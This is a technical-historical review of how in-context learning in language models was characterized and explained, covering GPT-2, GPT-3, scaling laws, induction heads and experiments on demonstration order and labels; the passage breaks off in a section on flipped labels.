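# How in-context learning was described and then explained, from GPT-3 to 2026

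## Language models, prompts, and describing a phenomenon before explaining it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to improve its predictions by using material in its prompt, the text that a user supplies, while the numbers that make up the model stay fixed. If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, the model will usually continue with a French version of the fourth, although nobody has retrained it for translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, named this ability. Other researchers have since proposed that the model infers a hidden task, that particular components copy patterns, or that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt. These proposals do not all explain the same thing,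 because the researchers started from different descriptions of in-context learning and measured it in different ways.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens may be whole words or fragments of words, and the divisions can look odd. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41".

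Loss measures how badly the model did at one position. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53 nats. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. Because the scale is logarithmic, a given drop in loss always multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor. A drop of 0.4 nats multiplies it by about 1.5, whether from 0.02 to 0.03 or from 0.4 to 0.6.

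The model's weights, or parameters, are the stored numbers that determine its predictions. They start out random. In pretraining, a computer runs the model on a very large amount of text, averages the loss, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. It repeats this process many times. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material, such as legal documents or worked examples of a single task. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning a model for a new task usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Researchers use the term "in-weights learning" for the knowledge that training stores in the parameters. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates while it processes a particular text.

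### Inside a transformer

Almost all the models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then reads the vectors, computes an update, and adds it back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. In GPT-3 it has 12,288 entries and runs through 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

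Most layers in a transformer have two parts. A feedforward network processes each position separately. Attention heads, of which GPT-3 has 96 per layer, move information between positions. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, a head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, a key for what a position offers as a match, and a value for what the head will copy from it. The output at position $i$ is

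$$a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W^O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The head takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position up to and including the current one. The dot product is large when two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the key, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head averages the values with those weights. A last matrix $W^O$ then resizes the result so that it can be added to the running vector. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output consists mostly of the first position's value.

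Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no feedforward networks. They found that each attention head in effect raises the probability of certain triples, made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, a head might learn that "keep" followed later by "in" makes "mind" likely, and that "keep" followed later by "at" makes "bay" likely. Because the head calculates which earlier tokens to attend to separately from what to predict, it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay". Many of the heads mainly copied earlier tokens, making them more likely to appear again.

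The limits of a single layer matter more for the later history. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and, a page later, "Ada" again. To predict "Lovelace", a head at the second "Ada" should put its weight on the token after the first "Ada". But in the first layer, the key for "Lovelace" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about the "Ada" before it. The head could easily find the earlier "Ada", but it would then copy information about "Ada" rather than "Lovelace".

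Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem. In their proof, Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them and must name that bit after a single message from Alice. Her message needs at least $k$ bits, since she does not know which one Bob wants. Both inputs can be combined into one sequence in which Alice's bits take every second place. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and one more question mark ends the sequence. A model that can complete repeated patterns will then output the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is Bob's answer. In a one-layer transformer, every token contributes separately to the weighted average at the last position, so Alice could add up the contributions of her own tokens and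 send Bob the subtotals, and he could finish the calculation. With $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ entries and $p$ bits of precision, that message takes on the order of $hmp$ bits. It cannot be shorter than $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The bound does not apply to two-layer transformers, because a head in the first layer can write into each position which token came before it. They need only a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed size, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

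Researchers study what a head contributes to a trained model by disabling it and measuring what the model can no longer do, a method called ablation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, set a head's output to zero, so that it added nothing to the running vector, and compared the method to knocking out a gene. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the rest of the network. Some experimenters therefore substitute the head's average output over a set of reference texts (mean ablation) or its output on an altered version of the same text (resample ablation). The choice of replacement can change the measured damage. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because a second head may do the same work and make up for the loss.

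### A few-shot prompt and its parts

The standard experiment on in-context learning uses a prompt of this form:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.
Review: The soup was cold and the waiter rude. Label: negative
Review: We stayed an hour longer than planned. Label: positive
Review: I would not send my worst enemy there. Label:
```

The first line is an instruction, which experimenters often leave out. The next two lines are demonstrations, each pairing an input with its correct answer, called a label. The last line is the query, an input whose label the model must supply. The formal definition in *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) also includes a set of candidate labels, here "positive" and "negative", and the model's answer is the candidate with the highest score. In the simplest version, the score is the probability of that label as the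 next token.

A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Few-shot accuracy is the share of test queries that the model answers correctly when given demonstrations. Measuring how much the demonstrations contribute also requires the zero-shot accuracy, because the model might answer many of the queries correctly without them.

### Learning to learn

Brown and colleagues described few-shot prompting as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, an older idea in machine learning. Meta-learning has two loops. In the slow outer loop, training on many different tasks adjusts the weights so that the system adapts well to new tasks. In the inner loop, the system adapts to one task from a handful of examples. Millière and Buckner describe a direct application of meta-learning by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained an ordinary transformer on a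 stream of distinct artificial tasks and found that it could then combine familiar elements in new ways from a few examples.

For language models, Brown and colleagues treated pretraining as the outer loop and the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, as the inner loop. The tasks occur in the training text without anyone designing them, because some documents contain several examples of the same small task. Jurafsky and Martin mention lists of frequently asked questions and sentences that appear beside their translations. A model predicting the tenth answer on such a page can use the nine above it.

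Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms, including "meta-learning," were meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch when it reads the prompt or simply recognizes a pattern from training. Two years later, Olsson and colleagues thought "meta-learning" was not neutral, because to them it suggested that the model acquires a new ability when it might only be locating an old one.

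### Describing and explaining

The footnote describes an improvement in performance on a task after a few demonstrations, with no change in the weights, but does not explain why it happens. Scientists need a working description like this before they can look for causes. Here, a characterization means a description of what a phenomenon is, when it occurs and how to measure it.

Superconductivity shows how much a theory can depend on how the phenomenon is described. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that the electrical resistance of mercury vanishes a few degrees above absolute zero. For two decades physicists characterized the phenomenon as perfect conduction and wanted a theory to explain how current could flow without hindrance. Then in 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld cooled metals in a magnetic field and found that they pushed the field out. A perfect conductor should instead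 keep whatever field was inside it when its resistance disappeared. A theory of vanishing resistance alone would therefore be incomplete, and no measurement of resistance, however precise, would have revealed what was missing. Philosophers of science call this kind of change in how a phenomenon is described recharacterization.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that in-context learning had been characterized in at least two ways from early on. One is few-shot learning of specific tasks, usually measured by few-shot accuracy. The other is the general fact that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. This token-loss difference is larger when the model gains more from context. They acknowledged that the two positions were somewhat arbitrary, though other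 choices did not change their conclusions. They preferred the second characterization because it was more general and did not depend on a choice of tasks, but they accepted that it did not isolate particular behaviours.

The restaurant prompt above is in-context learning under both characterizations, but easily predicting a surname in a novel after its first appearance counts only under the second. A full explanation of how a model copies repeated names might therefore account for a good part of the token-loss difference but reveal little about how a model classifies reviews.

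A measure can also stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads in small models one at a time. For most heads that do not complete repeated patterns, this seemed to increase in-context learning. Their explanation was that some tokens can be predicted either from ordinary knowledge of the language or from the preceding text. When a model loses some of that knowledge, the preceding text can improve its predictions more. The token-loss difference therefore goes up even though the model has become worse at prediction.

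### Three kinds of explanation

Even after researchers agree on how to describe a phenomenon, "why does the model do this?" can have different kinds of answer. One kind is a rule for how the model gets from prompt to prediction, which researchers test by comparing the rule's answers with the model's over many prompts. Another identifies the heads or layers that do the computing, and researchers usually test it by ablation. A third identifies a property of the training text that produced the ability, and researchers test it by training models on data with and without that property.

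The course notes *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) present two studies that show the difference. One traced demonstrated tasks to a few attention heads, whose combined output could trigger the same task in an unrelated text. The other compared small transformers' predictions on regression problems with those of textbook algorithms. Dong and colleagues cite work by Allan Raventós and others, who found that models do well on unseen tasks only once the number of different tasks in their training data passes a threshold.

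A successful account of one kind does not settle the others. Two algorithms may give the same output on every prompt in an experiment and differ on the next, and a list of important heads does not show what the heads compute. But the accounts do constrain one another. Sanford and colleagues proved a theorem about which architectures can carry out a given computation, and it rules out any account in which a small one-layer transformer completes arbitrary repeated patterns, whatever its training data.

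## How GPT-3's authors described in-context learning, 2019 to 2020

Researchers had built networks that learn from their inputs long before GPT-3. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, on examples from many mathematical functions. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. After they froze the weights, the network's predictions on an unfamiliar function still improved as it received more examples, because its memory could change.

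Brown and colleagues cited this work as one of the closest to their own method, since in both cases the adaptation happens in the activations. But Hochreiter and colleagues had designed every training sequence to teach one function, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 on ordinary web pages and other text not arranged that way.

### GPT-2's prompted tasks

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave a reason to expect that a model trained only to predict text would also learn other tasks. A system built for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input, but a system for many tasks also has to know which task to perform, and ordinary language can specify that. For example, a translation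 exercise can be written as one sequence, with the words "translate to french" followed by an English text and then the French text. Because the French text is part of the sequence, a model that predicted every part as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. In preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

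Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in everyday writing, because doing so would help it predict the text. They found such demonstrations in their training data, about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. In one, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" calls the French "parfum" somewhat better.

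To get translations out of GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers gave it example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The output scored 5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Even these low scores surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data and found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained. To get summaries, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but the average score dropped by 6.4 points without the hint, so the hint did affect the output. For factual questions, they put example questions and answers in the prompt, and GPT-2 answered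 4.1% of a difficult set correctly.

Radford and colleagues called all of this "zero-shot" because they never adjusted the weights for any of the tasks. In the conference version of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues objected that some of these prompts contained what were effectively training examples, and that "one-shot" or "few-shot" described them better.

### Loss along the length of a text

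In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss changes as its builders add parameters, data and computing power. The average loss fell smoothly, and each doubling of the parameters multiplied it by about 0.95. In an appendix, they also broke the loss down by position in a text of 1,024 tokens. For a model of a given size, the loss at position $T$ followed a power law:

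$$L(T) \propto T^{-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is positive and was larger for larger models. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the loss would fall by about 7% each time the position doubled, so the loss at the 500th token would be about 79% of the loss at the 50th. Kaplan and colleagues took the steeper decline in larger models as a sign that these models recognize patterns more quickly.

They also trained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network that Hochreiter and colleagues had used. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a text as well as transformers of the same size did, but predicted later tokens less well. The transformers' advantage therefore seems to come from making better use of the preceding text.

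The curve also reflects how training divides a model's capacity between positions. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on texts of only eight tokens, and even modestly sized ones beat the largest 1,024-token models on the earliest tokens because they could devote all their capacity to those positions. A model that devoted little capacity to the start of a text would show a steeper fall in loss even if it used context no better than another model.

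Kaplan and colleagues did not know whether the power law came from the structure of language or from the way transformers learn. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020) suggested that it came from the data. Loss followed a power law plus a constant across positions in text and across successive video frames, but in images it was highest at the first pixels and near the centre.

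In-context learning can be described as loss that falls over the course of a text or as learning a task from the prompt. The first description is broader, and Olsson and colleagues later based their token-loss difference on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown worked on both this study and GPT-3, so the GPT-3 team already had this measurement when they chose to describe in-context learning in terms of tasks.

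### The inner loop of meta-learning

Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" in May 2020 for what Radford and colleagues had done with GPT-2. The user specifies a task in the prompt, through an instruction, a few demonstrations or both, and the model completes further cases by predicting what comes next. In a footnote, they explained that people had been calling the method "zero-shot transfer", which was confusing when the prompt contained examples. They used "in-context learning" for the inner loop of meta-learning, the adaptation within a single forward pass. The same footnote took no position on whether the model was learning new tasks or recognizing ones from training.

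This definition is narrower than falling loss because it requires a task, but it is broad enough to include a model that follows an instruction with no examples. Elsewhere in the same paper, Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" as another name for few-shot learning, and they treated the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy as a sign of how good a model was at it. In that sense, the term covers only the improvement that comes from the demonstrations. The conference version also presented meta-learning differently, as a conclusion from the results. Few-shot accuracy was often much higher than zero-shot accuracy, which led them to suggest that language models could be understood as meta-learners.

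In its discussion of limitations, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" returned to the question of whether few-shot prompting teaches the model anything new. At one end of the range of possibilities it described, the training text already contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from scratch. The paper suggested that different tasks would fall at different points. Translation had to come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up words seemed especially likely to be learned from scratch. The paper called understanding how few-shot learning works an important and unexplored direction for research.

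### Eight models and three conditions

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested the models in three conditions: zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with a single demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as would fit into the 2,048-token limit, usually 10 to 100. They picked the demonstrations at random from each benchmark's training set. More demonstrations were usually but not always better, so where a separate development set existed, they used it to choose the number.

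For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, adjusted for length. On three datasets, they also divided each answer's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "Answer:", so that an answer would not be chosen simply because it is common.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes a figure that averages accuracy across 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion by measuring how much a model's loss falls between earlier and later tokens in a text. The drop was roughly the same in small and large models, because large models gain most of their advantage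 within the first ten tokens.

Demonstrations helped GPT-3 much more on some benchmarks than on others. It scored 19.9 BLEU translating Romanian into English with no demonstrations, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with the full few-shot prompt. One sentence pair cannot teach a model Romanian, so the demonstration must have helped GPT-3 use what it had learned in training. On a test of choosing the best ending for a short passage, GPT-3 got 78.9% right with no demonstrations and 79.3% with many.

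The LAMBADA test requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. A language model has no indication that the answer must be one word that ends the sentence, so it also gives probability to other reasonable continuations. Brown and colleagues wrote the demonstrations as sentences with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. They suggested that one example might not be enough for the model to recognize the pattern. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. The task itself was familiar, and much of the improvement probably came from showing what kind of answer was wanted.

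### Scrambled words

Brown and colleagues made up five word puzzles to test for learning that could not have come from training. They took the 10,000 most common English words with 5 to 14 letters, distorted each one, and asked the model to restore it. Each few-shot prompt contained 100 demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter model.

| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
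|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random characters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Put rotated letters back in order | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
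| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

Brown and colleagues concluded that the model does appear to learn these tasks at test time. It could rarely do them from an instruction alone, and they thought such artificial puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training text, although they could not be certain. Accuracy on removing random characters also rose with the number of demonstrations, more steeply in larger models. The puzzles were not easy for the model. Its tokens usually cover a large part of a word, so it had to work out the spelling inside them, and in the anagram and rotation puzzles it also had to search for an English word that fitted.

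The low zero-shot scores are weaker evidence than they look. An instruction alone was not enough to get the answers, but the model may have misinterpreted it, or it may not have triggered a skill the model already had. The Romanian score nearly doubled with one example, though that ability certainly came from training. The web also contains text similar to these puzzles, such as anagram games and spam that breaks up words with punctuation to get past filters.

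The hundred demonstrations that helped GPT-3 with the other four puzzles did not help it reverse words, although reversal is the easiest of the five rules to state. If GPT-3 could learn any simple rule from examples, it should have learned this one. Demonstrations may help only when the model already has most of the skills a task needs. Alternatively, tokens may have made reversal especially hard, because the model has to spell out a word backwards, letter by letter. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use a rule that could not have appeared in the training text and did not depend on spelling.

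In the arithmetic tests, GPT-3 was given demonstrations and got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. To check for memorized answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers came from mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating.

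### How in-context learning came to be called surprising and emergent

Later papers often describe in-context learning as a surprise that arrived suddenly with GPT-3. In *Resources and Few-shot Learners for In-context Learning in Slavic Languages*, Štefánik, Kaldčík and colleagues (2023) wrote that researchers first observed it "as an emergent ability of GPT-3". Citing Brown and colleagues, they added that, without special training, it seems to emerge only in models with far more than 10 billion parameters.

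Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as a test of whether in-context learning improves with scale. They thought it might, because loss had fallen smoothly as models grew and loss tracks performance on many tasks. In the conference version, they wrote that they were extending known trends by another two orders of magnitude. In their list of contributions, they credited Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. For most tasks they reported "relatively smooth scaling" in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions. Their results did not show a threshold at 10 billion parameters. With demonstrations, their 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the previous best result on LAMBADA, which came from a model with 17 billion.

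Before GPT-3, Radford and colleagues used the word "surprising" for GPT-2's translations, and again in their conclusion for the number of tasks that large models begin to learn without supervision. When Brown and colleagues submitted the GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS in 2020, one reviewer called the zero-shot and few-shot results "surprisingly effective". These remarks were about how well the method worked. In November 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues began a paper by calling in-context learning a "surprising ability" of models like GPT-3. They treated the ability itself as something that needed a theory, and explained it as inference about a hidden task.

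In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford used "emergent" for behaviour that arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. They described in-context learning as an emergent property that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". It was not specifically trained for, since nobody had designed the training of GPT-3 around few-shot prompts. But the claim that it was not anticipated is hard to reconcile with the speculation of Radford and colleagues in 2019 or the hypothesis of Brown and colleagues in 2020.

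Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent" differently in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models. Their examples included few-shot arithmetic, where the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero. Their claim is about particular tasks presented in few-shot prompts. A model may fail at three-digit addition and still make good use of demonstrations in an easier task, so a jump in arithmetic scores is not evidence that in-context learning as a whole appears suddenly.

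### Do the jumps come from the metric?

Brown and colleagues reported one clear exception to their smooth trends. With demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic less than 10% of the time. They called the largest model's improvement "a significant jump".

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. The probability that the whole answer is right is $p^5$, which is about 3% when $p$ is 0.5, 33% when it is 0.8 and 77% when it is 0.95. The model can therefore improve gradually on each token while its share of fully correct answers stays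 near zero and then rises sharply. This applies directly to the GPT-3 arithmetic tests, where Brown and colleagues gave credit only for exactly correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they replaced exact accuracy with a score that counts wrong tokens, the sharp jumps became smooth improvements. Larger test sets also showed that small models, which had seemed to have no ability, did better than chance.

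This weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, since a metric that gives partial credit would have shown progress earlier. Exact accuracy is still the right measure for some purposes. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with four of its five tokens right, so for that person the model does become useful quite suddenly.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This threshold appeared with continuous metrics as well as all-or-nothing ones.

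Smooth averages can also hide sharp changes. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures the loss on individual tokens during training. The loss on a typical token follows an S-shaped curve, staying high for a while and then dropping. The loss drops early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer. When the timing of these drops follows a power law, the average loss over all tokens is a smooth power law too. These results describe how a model changes over training, so they do not directly show what happens across models of different sizes.

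Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, studied performance on individual tasks. Even where the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, stops improving on others, and gets worse on others. They trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve. Performance on individual tasks is therefore often predictable, but no single type of curve describes all of them.

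The smooth lines in Brown and colleagues' figure are averages over 42 benchmarks, so they could hide jumps on some of them. It is also unclear whether arithmetic accuracy jumped or rose gradually between the two largest models, because the largest has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter model and there are no models in between. The steps between the seven smaller models are all less than threefold.

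## What demonstrations contribute: experiments on prompts since 2021

Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations teach a model a task or only help it find one that it learned in training. From 2021, other researchers studied this by changing the demonstrations and measuring how the answers changed. They reordered the examples, gave them random or reversed labels, and replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences. These experiments did not require access to a model's weights, so researchers could run them on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface.

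### The order of the demonstrations

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, prompted a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with two correctly labeled sentences from film reviews, one negative and one positive. The model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly when the negative example came first, but only 51.3%, about chance, when the same two examples were reversed. Zhao and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, but they found similar swings elsewhere. For one set of four demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order.

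They traced the swings to biases in the model's answers. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often in the prompt, and even more towards labels near the end. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. It was also biased towards words that are common in ordinary text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

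Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by asking the model to classify an input with no content. They kept the demonstrations and put "N/A" where the test review would go. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but for one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Calibration divides the probability of each label $y$ for a real input by its probability for the empty one, and picks the label with the highest ratio:

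$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid \text{demonstrations},\, x)}{p(y \mid \text{demonstrations},\, \text{"N/A"})}$$

Suppose the model gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive. The ratio is 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, for "Negative", so the calibrated answer is negative. Calibration raises the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no extra labelled data. With eight demonstrations, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%.

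Calibration also changes how much demonstrations seem to help. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories into four topics, the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with no demonstrations and 79.1% with eight. After calibration, it scored 73.9% and 84.3%. The gap shrank from 35 points to 10, so most of the apparent benefit of the demonstrations came from correcting a preference for certain label words. But on a test of sorting questions by type, eight demonstrations lowered the same model's accuracy by about two points before calibration and raised it by about ten afterwards.

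Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether some orders of demonstrations work well for every model. They tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on GPT-2 with 0.8 billion. When they ranked the orders by accuracy for each model, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, so knowing which orders worked well on one barely helped predict which would work well on the other. Calibration raised accuracy but left a large spread between orders.

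Bad orders of the demonstrations usually made a model give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to choose an order without labelled test data. They had the model write its own sample inputs, classified them under each order, and kept the orders that spread the answers evenly over the labels. On film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. The largest GPT-3 had little to gain on film reviews, where it averaged 93.9% and varied by less than a point between orders, but its accuracy varied by about seven points on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

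Order still matters in newer models, though usually much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5-nano, with 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt. They put each of ten sets of demonstrations in ten random orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so reordering the demonstrations changed accuracy almost as much as replacing them. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six points. An order that worked well on one set of maths problems gave only average results on another.

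A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the same material in eight random orders and found that a large share of test items were sensitive to the order.

### Random labels

If a model learns a task from its demonstrations, wrong labels should make it much less accurate. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3. They used two scoring methods with each model and counted the combinations as 12 models. Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable given the input, and channel scoring picks the label that makes the input most probable.

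The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 of them classification and 10 multiple choice. Min and colleagues compared three conditions: 16 demonstrations with correct labels, 16 with labels drawn at random from the task's own set, and no demonstrations. Models generally scored higher with correctly labeled demonstrations than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

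In a task with two labels, about half of randomly assigned labels will be correct, but together they carry no information about which inputs go with which label. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, still kept 97% of its improvement over no demonstrations in multiple choice, but it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

They then asked what the demonstrations contributed, if not the pairing of inputs with correct labels. They separated four aspects of a demonstration and disrupted three of them on a smaller set of nine datasets. The table gives the main result for the fourth, the label mapping.

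| Aspect | How the experimenters disrupted it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Label mapping | Paired inputs with random labels from the task's set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Input distribution | Replaced inputs with random sentences from another source | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four combinations of model and scoring |
| Label space | Used random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower with direct scoring, at most 2 with channel scoring |
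| Format | Gave inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The results suggest that the models used demonstrations to identify the kind of input, the possible labels and the answer format. They could get the connection between a review and the word "positive" from training. Min and colleagues therefore concluded that a model learns at test time if learning includes adapting to the input, labels and format, but not if it means picking up the relation between inputs and labels.

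The evidence for the narrower conclusion has gaps. Min and colleagues ran their two largest models, GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on only six datasets, so the averages mostly describe smaller models. The averages also obscure some large effects, including a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a test of sentiment in financial news. More importantly, all the tasks were established benchmarks, such as classifying sentiment or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model that can already do a task has little need to learn it from 16 examples, so its insensitivity to their labels does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar task.

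### Flipped and invented labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models demonstrations that contradicted what they had learned in training. In a sentiment task, they labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They tested OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-3, the later InstructGPT models and PaLM. They gave 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in a two-label task, twice as many as Min and colleagues had used.

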